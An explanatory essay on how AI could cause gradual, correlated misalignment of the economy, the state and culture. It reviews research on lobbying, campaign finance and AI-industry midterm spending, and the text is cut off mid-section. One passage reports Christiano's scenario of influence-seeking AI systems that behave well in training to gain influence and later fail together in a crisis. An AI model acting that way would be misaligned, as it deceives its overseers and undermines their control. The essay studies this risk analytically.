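# How misalignment in the economy, politics and information spreads and reinforces itself

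## What it means for the economy, politics and information to be misaligned together

An economy, a state and an information system are each a societal system, which is to say a large arrangement of people, rules and machines that produces collective outcomes such as prices, laws and common beliefs. The information system consists of the media, platforms, schools, AI models and shared beliefs through which people learn about the world and form preferences. The three affect each other all the time. Companies lobby legislators, legislators regulate companies, and both try to influence the news. So when one of the three stops serving the people who live under it, the others may get worse too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of their paper "Gradual Disempowerment", argued that advances in AI could bring about a joint failure of this kind, and that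 people might never recover from it. (Their name for the third system is "culture", a wider category than information.)

A societal system is misaligned to the degree that its outcomes depart from what the people living under it want. Every real system is somewhat misaligned. The economy is misaligned in a small way when a factory saves money by polluting a river where its neighbours swim. Politics is misaligned when a subsidy that most voters would scrap survives because its few recipients lobby hard for it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's six authors, gave clickbait as an example of misalignment in the information system in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Viewers may regret the time they spend on clickbait. Its makers know what they are making, but they lose their audience if they switch to long educational videos.

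The word "alignment" comes from AI research, where an aligned AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Aligned AI doesn't guarantee an aligned society. Duvenaud pointed out that the market would still reward clickbait even if every maker of clickbait had a perfectly obedient AI.

The definition is unclear when people want different things. Steelworkers favor a tariff on steel and carmakers oppose it, and it isn't obvious which outcome counts as aligned. This problem mostly doesn't affect the worry about AI, which concerns outcomes that almost nobody would endorse.

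### What keeps a system aligned

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two things that keep societal systems aligned with human interests. Explicit alignment is deliberate steering, as when people boycott a company, vote out a government, or cancel a newspaper subscription after a false story. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve human interests because it can't run without people. An employer who needs staff has to offer wages and conditions that somebody will accept. A government that lives off income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and educated. A newspaper depends on reporters' work and readers' attention, which limits how far it can drift from what either group will tolerate.

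Duvenaud summed up the political version of the argument to 80,000 Hours as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best recipe for growth. If machines did nearly all the work, a state could be rich and well armed even with an idle population, and states that kept sharing power might even fall behind those that didn't. Duvenaud described a similar but weaker effect in culture. Groups whose beliefs harmed them badly enough used to die out or adopt better beliefs. His example was the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. That pressure has faded as societies have grown richer and merged into one global culture, and AI introduces machines that produce culture and pass it to one another.

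Explicit alignment can depend on implicit alignment. A strike counts as explicit because it is deliberate, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. This dependence is a large part of why Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both kinds of alignment at once as it replaces human labour and thought.

### The two claims

The paper claims that misalignment in one of the three systems can worsen misalignment in the others. It also claims that if the systems become more misaligned, especially in a correlated way, the probable result is disempowerment, meaning that people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes.

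Disempowerment in this sense affects whole societies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, distinguishes it from the disempowerment that can affect a single user who relies too heavily on an assistant. Societal disempowerment is more permanent and pervasive, since people with no role in the central systems have fewer ways to act on their values. The study also proposes a stage in between, in which people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents.

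Correlation between failures in the economy, politics and information matters because people usually use one system to repair another. If only one is failing, they can still use the other two to correct it. For example, neighbours can ask the state to make a factory clean up a river. If an official takes bribes from the factory, reporters can expose him, and subscribers pay those reporters with money they earn in the economy.

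Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to expect failures to spread. First, the links between systems work regardless of human values, so a lobbyist's money moves a bill in the same way whether the bill helps people or hurts them. Second, fixing a problem in one system can shift the burden to another. If a government supports people whom employers no longer want, their welfare then depends on that government. Third, the same incentives act in every system, so firms, ministries and broadcasters all come under pressure to replace staff with something faster and cheaper.

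This outcome is not certain, and the paper doesn't claim it is. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that AI would strengthen the pressures that already lead to outcomes nobody wants, but would also help people see what was happening and coordinate against it. He said it was not at all clear which effect would dominate.

Three systems give six directed links, each a channel through which one system changes another.

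| From | To | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | State | A chemical company lobbies against a safety rule |
| State | Economy | A parliament taxes wages more heavily than machines |
| Economy | Information system | Advertisers fund a video platform, which promotes whatever holds viewers longest |
| Information system | Economy | A health scare on social media cuts sales of a food |
| State | Information system | A ministry writes the school history curriculum |
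| Information system | State | Television coverage of a scandal costs a minister the next election |

All six links can do good. Both patients' groups and chemical companies lobby, and some health scares are about real dangers. The table also leaves out how strong each link is. If lobbying changes one bill in a thousand, a misaligned economy won't affect the state much through lobbying.

### Three ways failures come to coincide

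Suppose that over ten years a country's wages stagnate, its parliament becomes less responsive to voters and the quality of its news declines. Several quite different sequences of events could have led to this.

Several systems may fail because of a common cause, without any of them affecting the others. For example, if a cheap AI model comes out and firms, ministries and newsrooms each independently use it to replace staff, all three will depend less on people.

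Damage in one system may instead spill over into another and stop there. For example, when firms replace staff, the government collects less tax from wages and relies more on tax from company profits, so ministers begin to listen more to the companies.

The effects may instead form a loop. The ministers, now attentive to companies, relax the rules on automation, so firms replace more staff and revenue from wages falls again. This is a reinforcing loop, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction. The same events could also set off a balancing loop, in which a change provokes a response that reduces it. For example, the dismissed workers might vote the ministers out, and the next government might restore the rules. Even in a reinforcing loop, a disturbance grows only if the loop gain, which is how much of the disturbance comes back after one trip round, is above 1. If the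 gain is below 1, the disturbance dies out.

*Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper on AI and culture, describes a loop through all three systems. Misaligned culture produces misaligned politics, which produces misaligned regulation of the economy, which speeds up the adoption of AI, which misaligns culture further. The paper treats culture as the start of the loop because that is where people form the values by which they govern everything else. This account is plausible, but the paper doesn't quantify any of the steps. Its evidence is that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, for which it cites a single work from 2014. Even if this is right, it bears only on the step from culture to politics.

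Researchers who study "polycrises", crises in several global systems that make one another worse, use nearly the same division, into common stresses, domino effects and inter-systemic feedbacks. An ageing population is a common stress because it fills hospitals and shrinks the workforce at the same time. The Covid-19 pandemic had domino effects, deepening inequality and prompting heavy government spending that fed inflation. The researchers also propose a feedback in which economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders into power, these leaders cut their country's ties with the world economy, and the resulting turmoil gives them more to blame on foreigners.

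The Cascade Institute's *global systemic stresses report* (2025) distinguishes stresses from triggers. Stresses build slowly and wear down a system's resilience, and researchers can track and model them. Triggers are fast events that tip a weakened system into crisis, and when and where they happen is largely unpredictable. A gradual fall in how much employers, governments and media depend on people would be a stress, so researchers could in principle track it as it develops.

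The concept of polycrisis doesn't fit misalignment perfectly, because a crisis is sudden and unstable, whereas a badly misaligned system can be stable enough to last for centuries, as slavery did.

What, then, does "correlated" mean? In statistics, failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. For two failures A and B,

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

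If an economy and a state each had a one-in-ten chance of failing badly in some period, the chance of both failing would be one in a hundred if the failures were independent. A higher chance would mean the failures were correlated. Kulveit and colleagues seem to use "correlation" to mean "in the same direction, at about the same time". They never define it statistically, which would require deciding what counts as a failure, over what period, and how to score the misalignment of an economy and of a state so that the two can be compared.

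Using "misaligned together" loosely has a drawback, because a common cause, a spillover and a loop can all produce the same correlation. Even if wages, political responsiveness and news quality had fallen together in forty countries, that would not show that any of the three had harmed the others. The claim that misalignment in one system worsens it in another requires evidence about the links themselves. The claim about disempowerment depends less on such evidence, because people who have lost influence over all three systems are in the same trouble whatever made the losses coincide.

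### Earlier versions of the idea

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published *What failure looks like*, an essay meant to replace the familiar picture of a malicious AI seizing power by surprise. In the first half, he argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that can be measured quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals that can't, such as less crime. In his scenario, corporations pursue profit until that mostly means manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces drive down complaints until that means suppressing them. Legislators work at seeming to solve problems until the public can no longer perceive the problems. For a while people notice and choose better measures, but eventually choosing them becomes too complicated for human reasoning. People do get richer for some time, and there may be no moment when everyone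 agrees that something has gone wrong.

Christiano mainly describes a common cause, with one force at work in every institution, but his captured regulators and misled public show that he also had links between institutions in mind.

The essay's second half adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training might produce them by accident, since behaving well in training is a good way to gain influence. They would make themselves useful until society could no longer recover from what Christiano called a "correlated automation failure". That point would most likely come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, and many of these systems would then lose their incentive to cooperate at the same time. A few failures would enlarge the original shock, pushing other automated systems into conditions unlike those they trained on, where they would fail too. Kulveit and colleagues'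 argument doesn't depend on influence-seeking systems, because it covers AI systems that do exactly what their operators ask.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event ends or permanently cripples humanity. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total. The paper analyses three linked subsystems (economic, political and military) and illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and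 mass unemployment compound one another. The details of the scenario, including the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, are assumptions rather than forecasts.

The catastrophe in "Gradual Disempowerment" could arrive in a growing economy with every institution still nominally in place, without the trigger and collapse that Kasirzadeh's requires. Duvenaud thinks a mixture of the two accounts is most likely: people's connection to state institutions weakens for some time, perhaps until machines do much of the military's work, and then something fast happens, such as a coup. Both accounts have drawn criticism, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, CBS News traced the phrase "gradual disempowerment" to the 2025 paper and illustrated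 it with a hammer factory where robots replace the line workers and AI agents run the business.

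## How economic power buys policy

Many studies examine how economic power influences the state, most of them about the United States, where companies have to disclose much of what they spend on politics. Companies spend money on elections, lobbying and jobs for former government employees. They also influence governments without paying anybody, because governments need private investment.

### Election spending

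American law restricts gifts to candidates more strictly than independent spending on their behalf. A company can't give its own money to a federal candidate, but it can set up a political action committee, or PAC, which collects voluntary donations, mostly from the company's managers, and passes them on in limited amounts. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling in 2010, corporations and unions have been allowed to spend as much as they like on advertising for or against a candidate, provided they don't coordinate it with a campaign. A lower court soon allowed "super PACs", groups that raise and spend unlimited sums on the same condition.

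Spending of this kind can change policy by changing who wins, even if no politician changes their mind. For state elections, *Citizens United* changed the rules only in states that had banned such spending, so researchers could compare those states with the rest. Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2012) estimated that the ruling raised Republicans' chance of winning a state legislative race by two to three percentage points.

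Money can also work without anyone spending it. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, modelled an interest group that can threaten to fund a candidate's opponent. In their model the median voter chooses candidate A over candidate B if

b + ε + W(τ_A) − W(τ_B) + m_A − m_B > 0.

Here b is the electorate's average leaning towards A, and ε is a random shock. W(τ) is how voters feel about the favours each candidate has promised the interest group, which voters dislike, and m is each candidate's campaign money. Only the difference between m_A and m_B matters, so a dollar for B hurts A as much as a dollar for A helps.

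Suppose the group gives A, the stronger candidate, $2,000 for her support and would give her opponent, B, $10,000 if she refused. Refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off relative to B. B has a reason to be friendly too, since the group could otherwise raise its gift to A from $2,000 to $10,000, a difference of $8,000. The group has paid $2,000 for support that would have cost $20,000 in ordinary gifts, $12,000 to A and $8,000 to B.

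Chamon and Kaplan checked the model against US House elections from 1984 to 1990. Groups without a party preference often gave to both parties but very rarely to both candidates in the same race, and they gave mainly to candidates who won easily. A group trying to decide elections would have given to candidates in close races. The pattern fits the model, but it would also fit groups that wanted to be on good terms with whoever took office.

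### Lobbying and the supply of expertise

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) points out that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This doesn't fit the way people often think of lobbying, as either trading money for votes or persuasion. The sums involved can also be surprisingly small. By one estimate the paper discusses, farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by $180.

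Hall and Deardorff theorize that lobbying is a subsidy. A legislator cares about many issues and has a small staff, so she can work seriously on only a few. When a lobbyist supplies policy analysis, political intelligence and draft text on one issue she cares about, that issue takes less effort to work on, and she does more work on it. Even without a bribe, if she cares equally about pesticide safety and farm exports, and only the exporters can afford to send experts, she may well spend her year on exports. The theory also explains why legislators listen to think tanks that have no campaign money to offer.

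If this is right, lobbying should matter most on subjects that legislators' staff know least about. AI is probably one of them, and AI companies employ many of the people who understand it.

Some corporate spending that looks charitable may be political. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that 6.3% of large US corporations' charitable giving may have political motives, about 2.5 times what PACs contribute in a year. Money also moves between channels. Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018) found in *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions* that limits on PAC contributions have large spillovers into lobbying and other political spending, so a study of contributions alone can miss a good deal of corporate political activity.

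### Jobs for former officials

*The Market for Political Influence* cites evidence that companies hire former officials as lobbyists for their connections rather than their expertise. Former officials who become lobbyists earn substantial premiums, but the premiums disappear when the politicians they are connected to leave office, even though the lobbyists still have the same expertise.

The prospect of such a job may influence officials while they are still in power, since a regulator who hopes to work for a bank has a reason not to antagonise banks. The Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007 restricted moves from government into lobbying. According to *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*, the shares of firms that lobbied fell in response, by 0.7% over three days and 1.4% over 21 days after allowing for the wider market. Investors seem to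 have thought the firms were losing something valuable. The act also restricted lobbyists' dealings with members of Congress and raised penalties, so the fall doesn't measure the value of the jobs alone.

### Dependence on private investment

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described the "privileged position of business". Governments need companies to invest and hire, because otherwise unemployment rises and voters tend to blame the people in office. A summary of the book on the blog Think in the Morning calls this an indirect veto over public policy. Companies don't have to make threats, because a finance minister can foresee that a tax might send a factory to another country. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* gives the example of Brandenburg, a German state whose social democratic government had to deal with Elon Musk over a large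 Tesla factory.

This resembles implicit alignment, except that the people the system needs are investors. Governments today also need workers and taxpayers, which limits how far they can go to please investors. If machines did most of the work, governments would need workers less and the owners of the machines more. This channel could therefore grow stronger even if companies stopped spending money on politics.

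It is also the hardest channel to measure because it leaves no records, and where it works best, nobody proposes the tax.

### When influence is worth buying

A company gains from political spending if

Δp × V > C,

where Δp is the change in the probability that a policy passes (or fails), V is what that outcome is worth to the company, and C is the cost.

Suppose a safety rule would cost a chemical company $400 million and has a 30% chance of passing. For $2 million, lobbyists can lower that chance to 29%. This saves the company $4 million on average (1% of $400 million), twice what it spent. It would break even if the lobbyists lowered the chance by only half a percentage point. Yet in 99 cases out of 100, the rule passes or fails just as it would have without them.

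The people the rule protects may have just as much at stake in total. But if 4 million of them share a benefit of $400 million, each stands to gain $100. Raising the chance of getting that benefit by one percentage point is worth $1 to each person, so none of them will hire a lobbyist.

An effect this small is very hard to detect. To detect a drop from 30% to 29% with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need more than 30,000 rules that companies had lobbied against and as many comparable rules that they had not. Lobbying may therefore be very profitable even when a study finds that it has no effect on whether bills pass.

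In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015), the economist Karam Kang quantified this calculation using 538 energy policies that the US Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, along with the energy industry's lobbying reports for those years. Kang tracked policies rather than bills because provisions can move between bills. An extension of a solar tax credit, for example, failed as part of an energy bill and then became law as part of the financial industry bailout. Of the 538 policies, 45 became law. Energy companies and their trade associations spent about $608 million on lobbying over the two years, and the top tenth of spenders accounted for three quarters of it.

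Kang estimated that a lobbying group would have to spend $3 million or more to change a policy's chance of enactment by 1.2 percentage points, even if nobody lobbied on the other side. The average policy was worth over $500 million to a group, so a change of that size had an expected value of over $6 million. Across the sample, lobbying returned between 137% and 152% on average. Competing lobbies cancelled about 20% of one another's direct effects.

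The estimated returns depend on an assumption, because companies report how much they spend on lobbying in total but not how much they spend on each policy. Kang assumed that groups lobby for or against a policy until another dollar would bring in only one more dollar. Groups that behave like this will almost always come out ahead on average, so the finding that lobbying pays is partly built into the model, and the data add an estimate of how much it pays.

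All the lobbying together changed the average policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points, or one policy in two thousand, which may be the more important number for the public. By that measure, the economy hardly affects the state through lobbying. But the measure covers only policies that somebody had already introduced, and a blog article by Kang (2015) on the same research notes that the mere presence of interest groups in Washington might keep others off the agenda. The model also doesn't include environmental groups as players. The 20% that rivals cancelled came from one part of the energy industry lobbying against another, such as coal against renewables.

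### What contributions buy

If influence is such a bargain, companies should buy far more of it. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) showed in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that it remained. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave about $13 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the US government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. Sugar producers contributed $192,000 in 1985 and kept a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. Returns like these should have attracted every large company, but 40% of the Fortune 500 didn't have a PAC. Existing PACs gave candidates $1,700 on average, when the law allowed $10,000.

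Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that contributions buy very little. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of how PAC money affects votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, the money had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They also analysed how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. In the version most favourable to finding an effect, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, whereas replacing the member with one from the other party moved it by more than 30. The effect of money disappeared when they compared each member's score only with the same member's scores in other years.

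They concluded that most political giving is a kind of consumption, more like giving to charity than investing. Most of the money came from individuals, who gave about $115 each. Even the 94 top executives in their sample gave only about 0.05% of their pay, close to the 0.04% of national income that went into campaigns.

This is good evidence that PAC contributions didn't buy many votes on the floor of Congress. But over 70% of the energy policies Kang studied failed before reaching a floor vote. And if Chamon and Kaplan are right about threats, the size of actual contributions is a poor measure of donors' influence.

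A company usually needs a legislator's attention before it can influence her, and there is better evidence that money helps at this stage. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports a field experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal political organisation that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. CREDO emailed 191 congressional offices, all of one party, to ask for a meeting with about a dozen of its members in the district, all of whom had given to political campaigns. The emails to 64 offices, chosen at random, called these members "local campaign donors", and the emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents". The emails were otherwise the same, and none suggested that the donors had given to that particular legislator.

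Donors and constituents were about equally likely to get some kind of meeting (48% and 43%), but donors more often met senior people. Donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 8 of 64 offices (12.5%), compared with 3 of 127 (2.4%) for constituents. These counts are small, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The two groups' emails differed by only a few words, so a donor who gives large sums and knows the legislator personally probably gets even better access.

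Greater access doesn't necessarily change policy. Only nine of the legislators later cosponsored the bill, too few to show whether the meetings mattered, and the share was the same in both groups. The finding on access may also not extend to local government. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five US states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. But municipalities are legally required to answer such requests, whereas a chief of staff can decline a meeting, so the two kinds of access may not be comparable.

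If politicians repay their donors, a company's shares should rise when the candidate it funded wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested this in *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), which they summarised for the Cato Institute. Because successful companies tend to back winners, the researchers looked at very close elections, where it is more or less luck whether a company's candidate wins. Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) reports that the data covered 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010 and nearly 150,000 contributions. Share prices rose by an average of 0.05% after a win, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second test, which used betting odds on 119 Senate races, also found no detectable effect.

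According to the summary for Cato, the data rule out any effect above 0.3% of a company's value. So friendly politicians and contributions don't matter much to companies, but the return on contributions could still be high. The median company in the study was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle, while 0.3% of its value is $3 million. Corporate PACs get most of their money from managers, and Fowler and colleagues add that even a gain at the upper limit wouldn't justify a contribution by any one manager.

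*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013), an earlier paper, reached a very different result. It compared companies that had backed winners in close special elections with companies that had backed losers, and found a gap of 1.7% to 6.8% of company value. Special elections happen at odd times, so they don't coincide with other political news. Fowler and colleagues' sample is far larger and covers many kinds of election, so their estimate is probably the better guide to the average case.

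However, neither design would detect the threats Chamon and Kaplan describe. In a close race, a credible threat to fund the opponent influences both candidates about equally. The interest group gets about the same support whoever wins, so investors have no reason to reprice its shares on election night.

*Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) examines whether *Citizens United* changed state policy. Before the ruling, 23 states banned independent election spending by corporations, and 15 of those also banned it by unions. The ruling struck down all the bans at once. The paper compares each of the 23 states with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of unaffected states whose policies had moved in the same way up to 2009, and measures how far the two diverged between 2010 and 2016.

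The top corporate tax rate fell by about 4% relative to the control, which would lower a 7% rate to roughly 6.7%. In the eight states that had banned only corporate spending, it fell by about 8%. Laws on civil lawsuits also moved in favour of corporate defendants, while laws on abortion, gun control and the compulsory purchase of land did not change significantly. This contrast is the most convincing part of the study, because a general swing to the right should have shifted abortion and gun laws too. An earlier study of the same ruling found no effect on policy, but it examined transfers from states to local governments, in which corporations have no common interest.

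Independent spending rose by 127% in the states that lost their bans and by 48% elsewhere, but independent spending by corporations and unions came to only about a fifth of what candidates raised themselves. Gilens and colleagues suggest that the ability to spend more when a policy threatens a company's interests may matter most. That would partly answer Tullock's puzzle, since politicians who expect such spending may give way before it happens.

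These studies conflict less than they appear to. A PAC donation rarely changes a vote, and a single friendly politician adds little to a company's value. But donors do meet more senior people, and states that had to let corporations spend freely on elections later taxed them a little less. The effects are small and are largest on issues like tax rates, where companies share an interest and most voters aren't paying attention.

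### The AI industry in the 2026 midterms

Most of this research describes companies that gave small sums, but AI companies and their backers spent heavily on the 2026 US midterm elections. By June, their super PACs had spent more than $37 million on congressional races, making them some of the biggest outside spenders, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on election spending, reports in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors by September. It says the industry copied the approach from cryptocurrency companies.

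Lobbying grew as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, nearly 60% more than in the same months of 2025, according to company disclosures added up in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group POGO.

These sums are large for politics but small for the companies. According to Campaign Legal Center, OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. Suppose a law were worth $10 billion to one of them, or about 1% of its value. Spending $180 million would then pay for itself if it raised the law's chance of passing by 1.8 percentage points.

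The money came from rival networks. One has $25 million from Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife Anna, and $100 million with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that holds a large stake in OpenAI. The other has $20 million from Anthropic and millions from anonymous donors. Both AI companies say they are independent of the groups. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic restricted its contribution to policy education. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic favours stricter rules and has supported state laws. So Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

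The networks mostly avoided each other, but they opposed each other in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents promptly. The network with ties to OpenAI's backers spent more than $7.5 million against Bores, and the Anthropic-backed network spent more than $7.5 million supporting him. A third group, Dream NYC, spent $1.7 million for Bores. Its two biggest backers work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI. Shortly before the vote on June 23, polls showed Bores and Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, in the lead.

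A race like this is a poor test of what money can do, because the two sides spent similar amounts. It may matter more as a warning to legislators in other states. Those considering an AI bill now know that it could draw $7.5 million of hostile advertising, and they can't be sure that anyone will spend as much in reply. If some of them drop their bills for that reason, the effect won't appear in spending records.

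One-sided races are hard to interpret too. In a Republican primary in Montana, a super PAC with money from OpenAI's co-founder spent $877,000 on ads for one candidate, who beat Al Olszewski by 30 points. But super PACs can back people who are likely to win anyway, as the interest groups in Chamon and Kaplan's data did, so a high success rate would be little evidence that their spending changes results.

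Most of the ads didn't mention AI, which may be more troubling. They praised one candidate for standing up to drug companies and quoted Donald Trump's praise of another. Voters who saw them had no way of knowing that AI policy was the reason for the ads, so they couldn't reward or punish anyone for it. Elections are one of the main tools of explicit alignment, and they work less well when ads don't mention the issue behind the spending.

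Competition between the networks only partly makes up for this. They disagree about who should regulate AI and how strictly, but both rely on money from people who build AI or invest in it. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Neither network was set up to promote that view. Similarly, no environmental group took part in the contest between coal and renewables that Kang describes.

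### Whether the money got its policy

The industry's main demand, according to Stan, is a single national framework that would override state AI laws. It argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. This is another example of Lindblom's channel, but here the threat is that a foreign rival will get ahead rather than that a factory will move away.

Congress has so far mostly refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision against them from a large budget bill. An attempt to attach a similar provision to the annual defence bill failed later that year. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month. In July 2026 the super PACs were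 still campaigning for a national framework.

The companies did better with the White House than with Congress. Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group, partly credits the industry's donations to Trump's inauguration in January 2025, which it says brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. Trump opposed state AI laws after the donations, but he might have done so anyway. Money also didn't protect every donor's interests. In June 2026 the administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful model, which forced the company to restrict access for everyone.

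Companies that want few rules also benefit whenever Congress does nothing. The American Action Forum, a nonprofit whose list POGO cites, counted at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress and classed about half as aimed at reducing harms. Most bills fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them, and only about 4% of all bills passed in the Congress that Kang studied. If most of the AI bills fail, lobbyists will probably get more credit than they deserve.

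The defeats of 2025 also came before the super PACs spent most of their election money. They spent it to change who sits in Congress and what its members fear, and the members elected in November 2026 don't take their seats until January 2027.

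## How policy reshapes the economy and closes the loop

Governments decide a large part of what companies earn. A taxi firm's profits depend on how many rivals the city licenses, and a drug maker's depend on how long its patents last. A company that influences such a decision can spend some of the resulting profit on more influence, which closes a loop between the economy and the state.

| Policy tool | Who gains | Who pays |
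| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | Firms that hold one | Firms that can't get one, and customers if prices rise |
| Subsidy | Recipients | Taxpayers |
| Government contract | The chosen supplier | Other bidders, and taxpayers if the price is too high |
| Merger approval | The merging firms | Customers and suppliers who lose an alternative |
| Limit on liability | Makers of a harmful product | People whom the product injures |
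| Selective enforcement | Firms that regulators leave alone | Competitors that regulators pursue for the same conduct |

Governments have good reasons to use most of these tools. Requiring surgeons to hold a licence, for example, makes patients safer. But a licence also raises its holder's income, whatever the reason for requiring it.

Suppose a cap on taxi licences earns the existing firms an extra $10 million a year, and they spend $300,000 of that on defending the cap. The cap does the most harm to drivers who would otherwise have started a firm, and they have no profits to spend on opposing it.

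### The Medici vicious circle

In a 2017 essay, "Towards a Political Theory of the Firm", the economist Luigi Zingales called this loop the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that dominated Renaissance Florence. Money is used to gain political power, which is then used to make more money.

Zingales didn't think every rich company would set off such a circle. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Foarta, Callander and Sugaya, 2021) lists the conditions he considered important, including the main source of political power, the state of the media market, the independence of prosecutors and judges, campaign finance law and the dominant ideology. For example, a bribe is riskier where prosecutors don't answer to the politician who took it, and a favour is riskier where newspapers can afford to investigate it. Zingales also argued for a "goldilocks" balance of power between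 the state and firms. If the state is too weak, firms can write its rules, and if it is too strong, they can't prosper without its favour.

This is a list of things to check rather than a theory that predicts when the circle will start. It gives no estimate of how independent the courts must be to make up for a weak press.

### Formal power and the power of wealth

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) explains how an economic elite can keep its position even after a political reform that should have ended it. The paper distinguishes between de jure power, which groups get from political institutions such as voting rights, and de facto power, which they get from their wealth, weapons or ability to organise.

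Their model has a small elite and many workers. Workers receive everything they produce if the labour market is competitive, but if it is repressive, the elite holds wages down and some output is lost. Suppose there are 10 landowners and 1,000 workers who can each produce $100 worth of crops. Repression wastes a tenth of the output and leaves workers with 60% of the rest. Each worker's income falls from $100 to $54, while each landowner's rises from nothing to $3,600. The workers lose $46,000 in total, more than the $36,000 the landowners gain, but each landowner has about 80 times as much at stake as each worker, and so has a much better reason to spend money on politics.

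In every period the two groups compete for control, and the elite wins if

φ_E × E ≥ φ_C × C + ω + η.

E and C are what the elite and the citizens spend on de facto power, and φ_E and φ_C measure how effective that spending is. ω is a random term for how well the citizens organise. η is the advantage that democracy gives the citizens, which is zero in a dictatorship. The winners choose the labour rules for this period and the political regime for the next.

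Under some conditions, repressive labour rules are as likely in a democracy as in a dictatorship. Democracy adds η to the citizens' side, but it also gives the elite a reason to spend more, and under these conditions the extra spending cancels η completely. In an extended version of the model, where changing the political regime is harder than changing the labour rules, democracy can survive while the economy still favours the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson call this "captured democracy".

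The main example is the American South after the Civil War. Slavery ended and former slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept a system of large plantations and cheap, uneducated labour well into the twentieth century. They did this by limiting workers' ability to move, taking away their votes, and using intimidation and lynching.

In this model, only the political regime carries over from one period to the next. The landowning elite therefore persists because of how much it stands to lose, not because growing wealth lets it spend more on politics. This suggests that looking for growing political funds may miss part of the feedback loop. But elites in the model are less likely to dominate if they gain less from repression, for instance because workers can easily move elsewhere, and a sufficiently strong democracy can become permanent.

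### A loop with a limit

Foarta and colleagues model the circle directly, with two competing firms and a self-interested policymaker. One firm has better technology than the other. The policymaker can set a minimum technology standard that only the leader meets, which shuts the other firm out of the market. The leader passes on a share of the resulting gain:

payment = ρ × (monopoly profit − profit with competition),

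where ρ is the policymaker's share.

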